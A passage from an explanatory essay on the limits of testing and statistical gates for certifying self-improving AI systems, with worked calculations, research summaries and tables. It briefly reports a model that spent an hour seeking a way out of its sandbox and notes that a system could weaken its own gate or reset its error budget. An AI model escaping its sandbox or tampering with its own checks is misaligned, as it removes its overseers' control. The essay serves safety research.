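According to Mondaq, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. But monitoring detects rare failures slowly, and by the time one appears, the device may have changed again.

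## Do small risks add up over many self-modifications?

A 5% doubt about one modification may be tolerable, but a system can modify itself thousands of times. Suppose the coding assistant proposes 1,000 harmful changes to its own code over its lifetime, and its gate lets through 1% of them. On average ten get in, and the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. To keep the chance of any getting in down to 1%, the gate would have to be a thousand times stricter, letting through only about one harmful change in 100,000. Even a 1% rate would be good for a present-day gate. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind the company's earlier incidents, though those bugs had already got past other checks.

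The calculation assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent. If the gate instead has a 1% chance of a blind spot that covers every harmful change, the chance that it lets in at least one of the 1,000 is only 1%, but in that case it lets in all of them. Whether or not the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so a limit of one in 100,000 per change is always enough to keep the total risk over 1,000 changes at or below 1%.

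Keeping old versions limits the damage in Zhang and colleagues' archive of coding agents, because a harmful change passes only to the descendants of the agent that adopted it. But a line of 50 successive changes, each with an independent 1% chance of adding a hidden defect, still has about a 39% chance of adding at least one.

Making a gate a thousand times stricter takes far fewer than a thousand times as many tests. If a harmful change makes the assistant fail once in 1,000 tasks, a gate that requires 4,603 clean tasks lets through 1% of such changes. A gate that requires about 11,500, or two and a half times as many, lets through one in 100,000. But the longer test also rejects more good changes. A version that fails once in 10,000 tasks passes the shorter test 63% of the time and the longer one 32% of the time.

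### Telling safe changes from unsafe ones

Scrivens (2026) argues in the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that this trade-off eventually stops a system from improving safely if its gate sorts changes by how safe they look. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposed change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions. The sum of the δₙ must be finite, which leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets in. The sum of the tₙ must be infinite, because otherwise the system accepts a limited number of improvements and then stops.

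The gate judges each change by some measurement x, such as a test score. Let L(x) be how many times more often safe changes produce x than unsafe ones do. Scrivens assumes that the two kinds overlap, so that unsafe changes sometimes produce any measurement that safe ones produce. Let a(x) be 1 if the gate accepts a change that measures x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then, averaging over unsafe changes,

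δ = average of a(x), and t = average of L(x) × a(x).

The second equation uses the same reweighting as importance sampling. Hölder's inequality, a standard rule about averages of products, then gives

t ≤ C × δ^β,

where β is a power between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how well x separates the two kinds of change. In the simplest case β is ½ and C is the square root of the average of L².

Suppose the scores of safe changes follow a bell curve that lies one standard deviation above the curve for unsafe ones. With β = ½, C is about 1.65, so a gate that lets through one unsafe change in a million accepts at most 0.17% of the safe ones. The best possible gate at that error rate accepts 0.0087%.

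If the risk shrinks with each change as δₙ = c/nᵖ, with p above 1 so that the total is finite, the inequality gives tₙ ≤ constant/n^(pβ). When β is close enough to 1, pβ is also above 1, and the sum of the tₙ is finite too. For example, δₙ = 0.006/n² adds up to a total risk of about 1%. With β = ⅔, the expected number of improvements the gate accepts over an infinite future is then at most one third, even if every proposal is safe.

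Scrivens also calculates the most improvements the gate can accept in a fixed number of steps. If the δₙ may add up to 1 over a million steps, the best plan sets each to one millionth, and the gate accepts at most about 87 improvements. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, and concludes that self-improving systems should rely on such gates.

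### How far the argument reaches

The preprint's sole author acknowledges that the inequality is standard and claims novelty only for applying it to repeated self-modification. The proof is short and easy to check, so the main question is whether its assumptions fit self-modifying AI systems.

The first theorem covers risks that shrink like a power of n. If the risk δₙ shrinks more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk stays finite, but the accepted improvements can still add up without limit. Scrivens acknowledges this exception and relies instead on the ceiling, which applies to every risk schedule.

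If anything, the ceiling of 87 overstates what testing can do, because it assumes that all million proposals are safe and allows a risk budget of 1. With that budget, one unsafe change would get in on average if all the proposals were unsafe. With a total budget of 1%, the ceiling drops to about two. However, Scrivens accepts that an ordinary gate may work well enough for a system with only 100 or so changes and a large risk budget.

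The 500,000 on the other side of the comparison is much less certain. Scrivens's proof-based gate starts from a version that someone has already verified as safe with some margin, and it uses a limit on how much the system's behaviour can change for a given change in its weights. Any version close enough to the verified one must then also be safe. The 500,000 assumes that half of all changes are that close. In the preprint's tests, the gate accepted 28.6% of changes to a small controller and 35.2% of changes to a small set of added weights in the language model GPT-2. For GPT-2, "safe" meant only that a measure of the model's prediction error stayed below twice its starting value, and Scrivens estimated the limit from random trials. When the limit came from a formula, the safe region had room for between 2.3 and 11.6 training steps, depending on the model, before someone had to verify a new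 starting point.

This proof-based gate is a yes-or-no rule that uses one measurement, the distance from the verified version. It escapes the theorem because no unsafe change lies within the distance it accepts, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. A gate can therefore escape the theorem, whether it uses proofs or tests, if some measurement separates a fair share of safe changes from all the unsafe ones.

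It also matters whether the gate's ability to tell safe changes from unsafe ones stays fixed. If the score is an average over independent tests, running four times as many tests halves its random variation, which doubles the separation between safe and unsafe changes relative to that variation. The table applies Scrivens's formula to a million steps and a risk budget of 1.

| Separation, in standard deviations | Tests per change, compared with the first row | Ceiling on accepted improvements |
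|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 9 | 39,800 |
| 4 | 16 | 226,000 |
| 4.75 | 23 | 500,000 |

Testing each change 23 times as much closes the whole gap. Letting through one unsafe change in a billion instead of one in a million, while still accepting half of all safe changes, takes only 1.6 times as many tests as that. A tester who gathers slightly more evidence for each successive change could therefore meet both of Scrivens's conditions. The preprint's extension to changing circumstances doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the separation never exceeds a fixed limit. Scrivens also argues that a gate that learns from experience can't escape the inequality. That is true if the gate only moves its threshold, but collecting better evidence changes the measurement itself.

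For rare failures, even the first row of the table requires many tests. If an unsafe change causes one failure in a million uses, a thousand tests almost always give the same result for safe and unsafe versions, and reaching a separation of 1 takes millions of tests. If the tests never include the inputs that trigger the defect, the separation is zero however many tests are run.

### Giving each test a share of the risk

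Developers can also fix the total risk in advance and divide it among the tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests that share an *error budget*. Each test compares a proposed version with the current one on fresh examples, and the system adopts the new version only if the test shows an improvement. The kth test may wrongly accept a version with probability at most αₖ, and the αₖ must add up to no more than a chosen total, such as 5%.

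One suitable choice is αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which allows a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, 0.83% in the second, and so on. These add up to at most 5%, however many tests the system runs. The chance of at least one error can't exceed this sum, so the probability that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests aren't independent. Rejected proposals also use up part of the 5%.

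Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight trial tasks, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the gate, none did, and the program's final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%. The gate used 8.9 times as many trials. A simpler gate, which allowed every test a 5% chance of error, also avoided such changes in every run and used fewer trials. The experiment is therefore better evidence for testing on fresh examples than for the shrinking error budget.

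The shrinking budget also makes it harder for real improvements to pass. In a separate calculation, Wu and colleagues considered a modest improvement tested with at most 512 trials. It passed 29% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 5% of the time at the level allotted to the tenth test. At that stricter level, no test of that size could have passed it more than 15% of the time.

They also prove a result close to Scrivens's. If the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, a finite error budget allows only a finite number of accepted changes on average. They note that this number can be unlimited if the evidence grows stronger over time.

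Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested two gates of Wu and colleagues' kind on agents that revised the prompts, memory and workflow around a fixed language model. Over 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one gate accepted no changes and the other accepted three. Their own gate, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a chosen margin. They set the limit at 30% and the margin at ten percentage points. This is a weak guarantee, but on average only 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were not improvements, and the agents' scores rose by 24.8 points.

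A margin creates a risk that accumulates. Wu and colleagues report that earlier work on medical software called this *bio-creep*. If each version may be up to one point worse than the last, 20 accepted versions can lose 20 points in total. The rate of rare failures can multiply. If a gate can't distinguish a failure rate from one twice as high, ten versions in a row could each double the rate, and the last would fail 1,024 times as often as the original. Comparing every version with the original, or with a fixed limit, prevents this drift.

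Both kinds of guarantee apply to average scores, and Wu and colleagues state that theirs doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. The assistant's faulty file-splitting routine could therefore pass either kind of gate.

### Why a test suite wears out

New test examples are expensive, so developers tend to reuse the same test suite. Suppose the assistant's gate consists of 500 tasks, of which a version solves 80% on average, and chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 points either way. The assistant proposes 1,000 changes that have no effect. If the chance variation is independent across versions, the best version will score about 86%. A gate that accepts any version scoring higher than the current record will accept about six of these useless changes. It will then probably reject a real improvement of three points, because that version will score about 83%, below the record.

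Besides benefiting from luck, a proposer that learns from its scores can adapt to the peculiarities of the 500 tasks, which raises its score without improving its ability. Zhang and colleagues' agents also read the logs of their benchmark attempts, which can reveal far more about the tasks than a score would.

Gao and colleagues measured how often such a gate makes mistakes. Their simplest gate accepted any version that scored higher on tasks from a reused pool. Of the changes it accepted, 45.59% showed no improvement on a separate set of 300 examples. Agents using this gate still gained 23.6 points on average, only about one point less than TRUST's. Chance moves a score on 300 examples by two or three points, so some of the results for small changes must also be wrong.

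Developers can reuse a test suite for longer if they hide the scores. If the proposer learns only whether each change passed, and the gate accepts at most ten changes out of 1,000, the limited number of possible answer patterns can lead to at most about 2 × 10²⁵ different versions. The probability that a version's score exceeds its true ability by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of tasks, so a suite of about 300,000 tasks is enough to be 95% confident that none of those versions scores more than one percentage point too high. Using a fresh suite for each of the 1,000 changes would take about 50 million tasks in total.

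The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, also limits what each use of a hidden test set reveals. Gao and colleagues instead require stronger evidence for a change when the examples used to test it have been used before. Without this correction, 23% of the changes TRUST accepted on one benchmark were not improvements, and a strong enough correction reduced this share to zero. They have no method for choosing the right strength from the data.

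Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence it gives about rare failures. Once the assistant's developers have repaired every failure on a fixed set of 3 million tasks, the assistant is certain to pass them all, so the rule of three no longer applies to that result.

### Limiting what the system can become

A test suite can stay reliable through unlimited reuse if developers limit in advance what the system can become. Wang and colleagues express this limit as *capacity*, which they measure by the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Their example is a learner that sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can sort any d + 1 numbers in any way. If the learner raises the degree whenever that improves its fit, it will eventually be able to fit any data, including noise, and a good fit will no longer show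 that it has learned anything.

Consider the set of all rules that a system could reach by modifying itself. A learner can be sure of getting close to the best of these rules, given enough data from any source, if and only if the whole set has bounded capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because many small families of rules can together have unlimited capacity.

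To stay within this boundary, they propose a gate with two checks. The new version must belong to a family whose capacity is at most K, which the developers fix before they look at the test data. Its measured error must also be lower than the old version's by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family. In the worst case, the old version's error is measured ε too high and the new one's ε too low, so a measured gain of 2ε + τ leaves a real gain of at least τ. Because ε holds for every rule in the family at once, developers can reuse the same test set for any number of modifications.

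The check on measured error requires many test examples. Apart from a constant, ε is about √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted chance of error. With K = 100 and a million examples, ε is about one percentage point, so a change must improve the measured score by more than two points. To certify differences of one in a million, the developers would need about 100 trillion examples.

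The margin τ also limits the number of accepted changes. If the system starts with an error rate of 20%, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 5%, and each change must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point, the gate can accept at most 30 changes. No gate that requires a minimum gain on a fixed measure of error can therefore meet Scrivens's demand for endless accepted improvements. Scrivens defends the demand by arguing that any finite number would be arbitrary.

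Wang and colleagues' boundary concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. They acknowledge that large neural networks often perform well with far more capacity than such guarantees allow, so a system that crosses the boundary may still work well. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the joint capacity of an agent that edits its prompts, tools and weights together, and Wang and colleagues call this an open problem.

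Their guarantee also requires that the system can't weaken its own gate. If the gate can change, every change must preserve the cap on capacity, and something must check that it does. They don't claim to have solved this regress. Wu and colleagues avoid it by placing the judge, the test data and the record of the error budget outside the system's reach. Otherwise the system could restart the count of tests and get a new 5% budget each time. After 14 restarts, the chance of at least one mistake could be above 50%.

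Zhang and colleagues likewise keep the rules for choosing parents fixed, but they suggest letting the system modify these rules in future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents already let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

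## Does testing fall behind as the input space grows?

A system that keeps improving itself usually takes on more kinds of work. A coding assistant might start with Python files, then learn to read screenshots of error messages, and later operate a web browser. Each step adds an astronomical number of possible inputs, so testing seems bound to fall further behind. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people could keep control of a superhuman AI, argues this in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He says testers can cope with narrow, deterministic systems, but with general ones "you have infinite test surface, you have no edge cases".

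Certifying a failure rate hardly depends on the number of possible inputs, but it depends a great deal on several things that tend to grow with that number.

### Why the number of inputs drops out

Suppose a small program accepts 1,000 equally likely inputs and fails on one of them, while a large program accepts 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely inputs and fails on 10⁹⁷ of them. A random test of either program has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a failing input, so 3,000 random tests have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. This is why the 3/p rule relates the number of tests to the failure rate and does not include the number of inputs.

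If coverage means the share of possible inputs tested, the 3,000 tests cover about 95% of the small program's inputs and practically none of the large one's. But if it means how well the tests represent what happens in service, they cover both programs equally well, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small city.

The small program does have one advantage, since a tester can prove it correct by trying each input once. The input space soon grows too large for this, and after that, making it another 10⁷⁰ times larger does not change the calculation.

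Yampolskiy also says in the interview that testers can rule out only the bugs they find. This is true of individual defects, but a random sample with no failures puts an upper bound on the combined failure rate of all defects, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as they cause failures under the tested conditions and the judge recognises those failures. His complaint that nobody knows what to test for in a general system, or what the right answers look like, is more serious because it concerns these two conditions.

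A program with a low failure rate can also have many failing inputs. If a program has 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely inputs and fails on one in a billion, it has 10⁹¹ failing inputs, and an attacker looks for those instead of drawing inputs at random. A blind search would take about a billion tries on average, but attackers have hints, just as testers do. A larger input space helps attackers by giving them more places to look.

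### More code and more kinds of input

New abilities usually come with new code, and new code has defects. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on the failure rate remaining after T tests, N/(eT), is proportional to the number of defects N. Suppose the assistant's ordinary code grows from 20,000 lines to 200,000, with one defect per 1,000 lines throughout. After a million tests and repairs, the bound is one failure in 136,000 uses for the smaller codebase and one in 13,600 for the larger. The larger codebase needs ten times as much testing to reach the same bound as the smaller one.

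The assumption that defects grow in proportion to code size is only rough. Littlewood warned in 1996 that the proposed measures of a program's complexity really measured its size, and that nobody had established a useful relationship between them and dependability. He also said that novelty affects dependability, especially when software performs functions that no earlier system could. A self-improving system adds both size and novelty.

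New kinds of input cause a different problem because nobody knows how common they will be. Suppose the assistant has passed three million tests on text files and 3,000 on screenshots, all without a failure. The tests support a failure rate of at most one in a million on text and one in 1,000 on screenshots. If one task in 1,000 involves a screenshot, they support an overall failure rate of at most about one in 500,000. If one task in five does, that limit rises to about one in 5,000.

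Developers can protect themselves against any change in the mix of inputs by certifying each kind separately, but this multiplies the number of tests by the number of kinds. Certifying a failure rate below one in 100,000 for each of ten kinds takes three million clean tests in total. If the kinds are combinations of four features with ten values each, such as programming language, file format, tool and type of customer, there are 10,000 kinds and the total is three billion tests. A larger input space therefore requires more tests if it adds kinds that developers want to certify separately.

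### Tests in proportion to use

Wider use matters even if nothing else about the system changes. Suppose developers expect V uses and will accept at most H failures among them, on average. The failure rate must then be at most H/V. Dividing 3 by this rate shows that 95% confidence takes

3V/H clean tests.

If developers tolerate ten failures in a billion uses, the tolerated failure rate is one in 100 million and they need 300 million tests. Doubling the number of uses while still tolerating only ten failures raises the requirement to 600 million tests.

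A self-modified system spreads its uses over many versions. If there are K of them, no evidence carries over from one to the next, and each has to meet the same limit on its own, the total becomes

3VK/H clean tests.

In the example, 100 versions require 30 billion tests, 30 times the billion uses they are meant to protect. Each version's bound still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so being 95% confident in all 100 bounds at once would take about 76 billion tests.

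Dividing by V gives the number of tests per use, 3K/H, which is the same for a thousand uses as for a trillion.

| Failures tolerated over the whole period | 1 version | 10 versions | 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 tests per use | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.01 (about a 1% chance of any failure) | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

The bottom row covers irreversible failures. To show by testing alone that a single, unchanging version has at most a 1% chance of ever causing one, testers need to run 300 times as many tests as the version will have uses.

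Developers could avoid the factor K if they wanted to limit only the total number of failures across all versions. In the example, three million tests of each version, 300 million in total, amount to a random sample of the billion uses. If none fails, the average failure rate is below one in 100 million with 95% confidence. But developers do not have this result until the last version has passed. By then the other 99 versions have gone into service, each after three million tests, which show with the same confidence only that its failure rate is below one in a million.

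The shortcut also stops working when a gate rejects each version that fails its tests and developers try another. If every proposed version fails once in a million uses, about one in 20 will pass three million tests. After about 2,000 proposals, 100 versions would have passed, and together they would cause about 1,000 failures instead of ten.

### What long tasks cost

Capable systems also take on longer tasks, and testers are running short of long tasks to give them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model would complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for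 the other 26.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in METR's suite take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

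Even if a model completed all five tasks, its failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. METR runs each task six times, but 30 runs of five tasks are not 30 independent tests. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore gives much less information than trying a new one.

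METR gives similar reasons for not reporting the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring this would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. If one task in 100 has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfect model scores 99%.

The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the shortage of long tasks is easy to fix, and that METR has the money to add tasks of between 16 hours and five days and should do so. That is probably right for measuring whether a model succeeds half the time, which a few dozen more tasks could show. But a bound of one failure in 1,000 needs 3,000 different tasks. At 16 hours per task, one human attempt at each would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 working years.

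Running the tests costs money too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs by AI agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. At that price, the 300 million tests for one version in the example would cost about $550 million, and the 30 billion tests for 100 versions about $55 billion. Prices vary a lot. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, at $2,829 for a leading model. It also reports a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. Testing with a cheaper set-up saves money, but the results describe that set-up and don't help developers who release a different one.

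Longer tasks make a system more expensive both to use and to test, so the number of tests per use does not change. If failures occurred at random times, a 16-hour run would provide as much evidence as 16 one-hour runs. But some failures appear only late in a task, as when OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. Short runs provide no evidence about such failures.

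Judging the results is harder to speed up than running the tests. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model could finish in about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people review every run that may have scored by cheating.

### Failures that need only a few conditions

One argument that testing can keep up with a growing input space is that most input combinations don't matter. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions must hold at once before a program fails. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, the failure requires two conditions.

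One study compared 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data with the results of earlier studies. Among 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 reports gave enough detail to analyze, and only three of those failures needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of the data needed more than six conditions.

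If failures generally depend on only a few conditions, testers can cover every small combination of conditions instead of every input. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, which has 10²⁰ possible combinations. Each test fixes all 20 settings and covers 4,845 combinations of four settings, so a modest number of tests can cover millions of such combinations.

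| Conditions that must coincide | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests possible in theory | Tests in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,000 | 100 | 180 |
| 4 | 48 million | 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| 6 | 39 billion | 1 million | 2 to 3 million |

Testing for combinations of a fixed size keeps up with the input space because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Doubling the settings from 20 to 40 raises the number of possible inputs from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, but the tests needed to cover all four-way combinations rise only from about 20,000 to about 25,000. But each additional condition that must coincide multiplies the number of tests by at least ten.

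The evidence comes from recorded failures. If a failure needed ten particular settings to coincide and every value were equally common, it would occur once in ten billion uses, so it would hardly ever be recorded. Kuhn and colleagues write that nobody can know in advance how many conditions the remaining failures need. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a later summary from the American standards agency where Kuhn works, reports that in several studies, covering four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but says this is not guaranteed.

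Most real settings have far more than ten values, so testers have to sort them into groups and assume the program treats everything in a group alike. The assistant's file-cutting defect needs only one condition, a file length that is an exact multiple of 1,000 lines. A tester who puts all files of 2,000 to 4,000 lines in one group and tests only a 2,999-line file will miss it.

Combinatorial testing suits language models less well than software with a short list of settings. Treating each token in a prompt as a setting would take at least 2.5 billion tests just to cover pairs. Testers can instead vary broader features, such as language, topic and tool, but Angell and colleagues found that the wording of a request alone can change the risk enormously. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work poorly for software whose failures depend on sequences of events, which is a concern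 for agents because they work through long sequences of events.

Even if a system passes every interaction test, its failure rate can't be estimated from the results, because the tests are not a random sample of use. Interaction testing is best seen as a low-effort way to remove defects before random testing begins.

### Testers that multiply with compute

Another reply is that AI systems can do the testing. Anyone with the resources to run a billion tasks can also run many testers, and the testers improve as models do. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* offers some support, since running agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut its evaluation time from weeks to hours.

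AI testers could relieve the shortage of people who write tasks and judge results, which currently slows METR down, but they can't change the number of tests per use. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both testing and using a system, and people tend to use a cheaper system more.

Suppose a company spends a tenth as much computing on tests as on serving customers, and each test takes as much computing as one use, so it can run one test for every ten uses. Setting 3K/H to one tenth gives H = 30K, so the tests can support a limit of 30 failures for a single version and 3,000 for 100 versions. Over a billion uses, 3,000 failures is one in about 333,000. That rate may be fine for a coding assistant, but it is far too high for a system whose failures kill people. The company could do much better on a failure it can name in advance, since the best sampling methods need less than a hundredth of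 the computing for some rare events. However, nobody has shown this for realistic failures at very low rates.

Yang, interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), calls verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems", because an AI system that can't tell whether its own inventions are good may get stuck after one round of self-improvement. But the same article reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, expects models to overcome the present barriers.

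### Zero defects or tested experience

Yampolskiy's case against permanent safety rests on more than the size of the test surface. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the premises of his argument from the same interview. One is that guaranteeing safety permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Another is that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

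The demand for zero bugs is too strong. A program can contain defects that cause a failure once in 5,000 years, as IBM's did, and still serve its users well. But the conclusion about testing doesn't depend on that demand. Suppose a system handles a billion uses a year for 100 years (V = 100 billion), and its developers accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the whole period (H = 0.01). One unchanging version then needs 30 trillion tests without a failure. Replacing the version once a year multiplies that number by 100.

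*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. It holds that only a narrow system can have a permanent safety certificate, because no algorithm can carry a safety check across a change that a general system makes to itself. For a fixed general system, it rules out a verifier that is infallible, complete and tractable at once. Statistical tests are not meant to be infallible, so this result doesn't show that they are futile. The paper does give a theoretical reason to expect that evidence will not automatically carry over after a self-modification, which the factor K accounts for.

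Schmidhuber co-wrote a very different proposal, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016). The three are sceptical of relying on proofs that a modification is correct, because the system might perfect itself towards a flawed utility function. They would instead raise a system gradually, as teachers raise a pupil, and check at each stage how well it understands what it has learned. They call the theory behind such checks a "test theory" and describe their paper as building towards one.

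The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, says each modification is "slowly phased in when vindicated, or dismissed when falsified" by experience. This catches common faults well. But if the assistant phased in its faulty file-splitting routine over 1,000 tasks, the routine would have about a 98% chance of causing no failure, and its speed would count in its favour.

Testing for understanding is meant to get more information from each test. A pupil who understands long division can solve new problems, and a system that understood its task might likewise need far fewer than 3/p tests. Nobody has calculated how many fewer. In slides on the approach, Steunebrink also assumes a world that is "not too deceptive and adversarial", which excludes the attackers who benefit most from a large input space.

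### When testing keeps pace

Whether testing keeps pace with use depends on how many failures customers accept and how often the system changes. Suppose the coding assistant handles a billion tasks this year and ten billion next year. If its customers accept one failure per 100 million tasks, 300 million clean tests per version are enough in both years, and testing becomes a smaller share of the work. If they accept ten failures a year in total, the number of tests grows tenfold, which matches the growth in use and probably in revenue. If the number of versions also rises from 10 to 100 a year, the number of tests grows a hundredfold, from 3 per task to 30. Testing then falls behind even if the assistant accepts no new kind of input.

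When harm is irreversible, testing alone is behind even before the input space grows, because it takes 300 tests per use for a 1% chance of harm. Anything that lets developers reuse old evidence reduces that number. If the new code gives identical results on the whole recorded history, developers don't have to start over. Wang and colleagues' cap on capacity also lets developers reuse test examples. However, Wang and colleagues note that some ordinary upgrades, such as a larger memory for looking things up, can raise capacity, while others, such as a different learning-rate schedule, leave it about the same.

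Developers can also choose K. The assistant could rewrite itself every night in a laboratory while customers use a fixed version that the developers replace four times a year. Each replacement would contain about 90 nights of changes, but black-box testing takes as many tests for 90 changes as for one. With a billion tasks a year and ten tolerated failures, the developers would need 1.2 billion tests a year, slightly more than one per task, but improvements would reach customers up to three months late. If the assistant instead changed itself every night while customers used it, each version would need 300 million tests before handling only about 2.7 million tasks.

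## What can support trust where tests run out?

Developers who can't run hundreds of clean tests for every use of a system have to rely partly on something else, such as a second system that checks the first, a gradual release, or a written argument that others can challenge. Each replaces some of the missing tests with an assumption.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several separately written versions of a program vote on each answer. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli doubted. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

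Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

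The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times, and three or more less than once. The actual counts were 1,255 and 704. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

The published counts also show how much a vote among three versions would have helped, averaged over every possible group of three.

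| | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| One version | 1 in 1,400 |
| At least two of three versions, as measured | 1 in 27,000 |
| At least two of three versions, if failures were independent | 1 in 920,000 |

Voting would have reduced failures about 19-fold, a worthwhile gain, but the reduction would have been 640-fold if the trio's members had failed independently. A developer who multiplied the individual failure rates would have underestimated the trio's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

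About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared cosines instead of angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one version fail 231 times, including all 37 times it made another version fail. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, the faults that survive testing are the most likely to coincide.

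They also warned that the result might not apply to other programs and did not show N-version programming to be useless. The versions had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

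### Can a model check its own copies?

Writing extra versions of a program used to be expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost so much that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, or one copy of a model checks another's work, the "teams" have the same training and weights.

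Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x, given the randomness in its choice of words. Two copies that answer separately both fail on x with probability f(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is

average of f² = p² + variance of f,

where p is the model's overall failure rate. The copies fail independently overall only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard for the model. The table shows three models that each fail once in 10,000 uses.

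| How the failures are spread | Two copies both fail |
|---|---|
| Every input fails once in 10,000 attempts | 1 in 100 million |
| One input in 1,000 fails on one attempt in ten | 1 in 100,000 |
| One input in 10,000 fails on every attempt | 1 in 10,000 |

On the bottom row, the second copy adds nothing. Real models are somewhere in between, as METR found with GPT-5. If a model always fails on a third of the tasks near its limit, always succeeds on another third and fails half the time on the rest, one copy fails on 50% of these tasks and two copies both fail on 42%. If the failures were independent, both copies would fail on 25%.

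Reviewing an answer is a different task from producing one, so a copy may notice a mistake it would have made itself. Developers can measure this by giving the reviewer work with known mistakes. But agreement between copies is poor evidence that an answer is right. Knight and Leveson describe an older proposal to save effort by running two versions on many tests and treating every result they agree on as correct. A fault that both versions share would pass all of those tests.

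Models from different companies may share fewer mistakes, but their joint failures may again be too rare to count.

### A simple safeguard behind a complicated system

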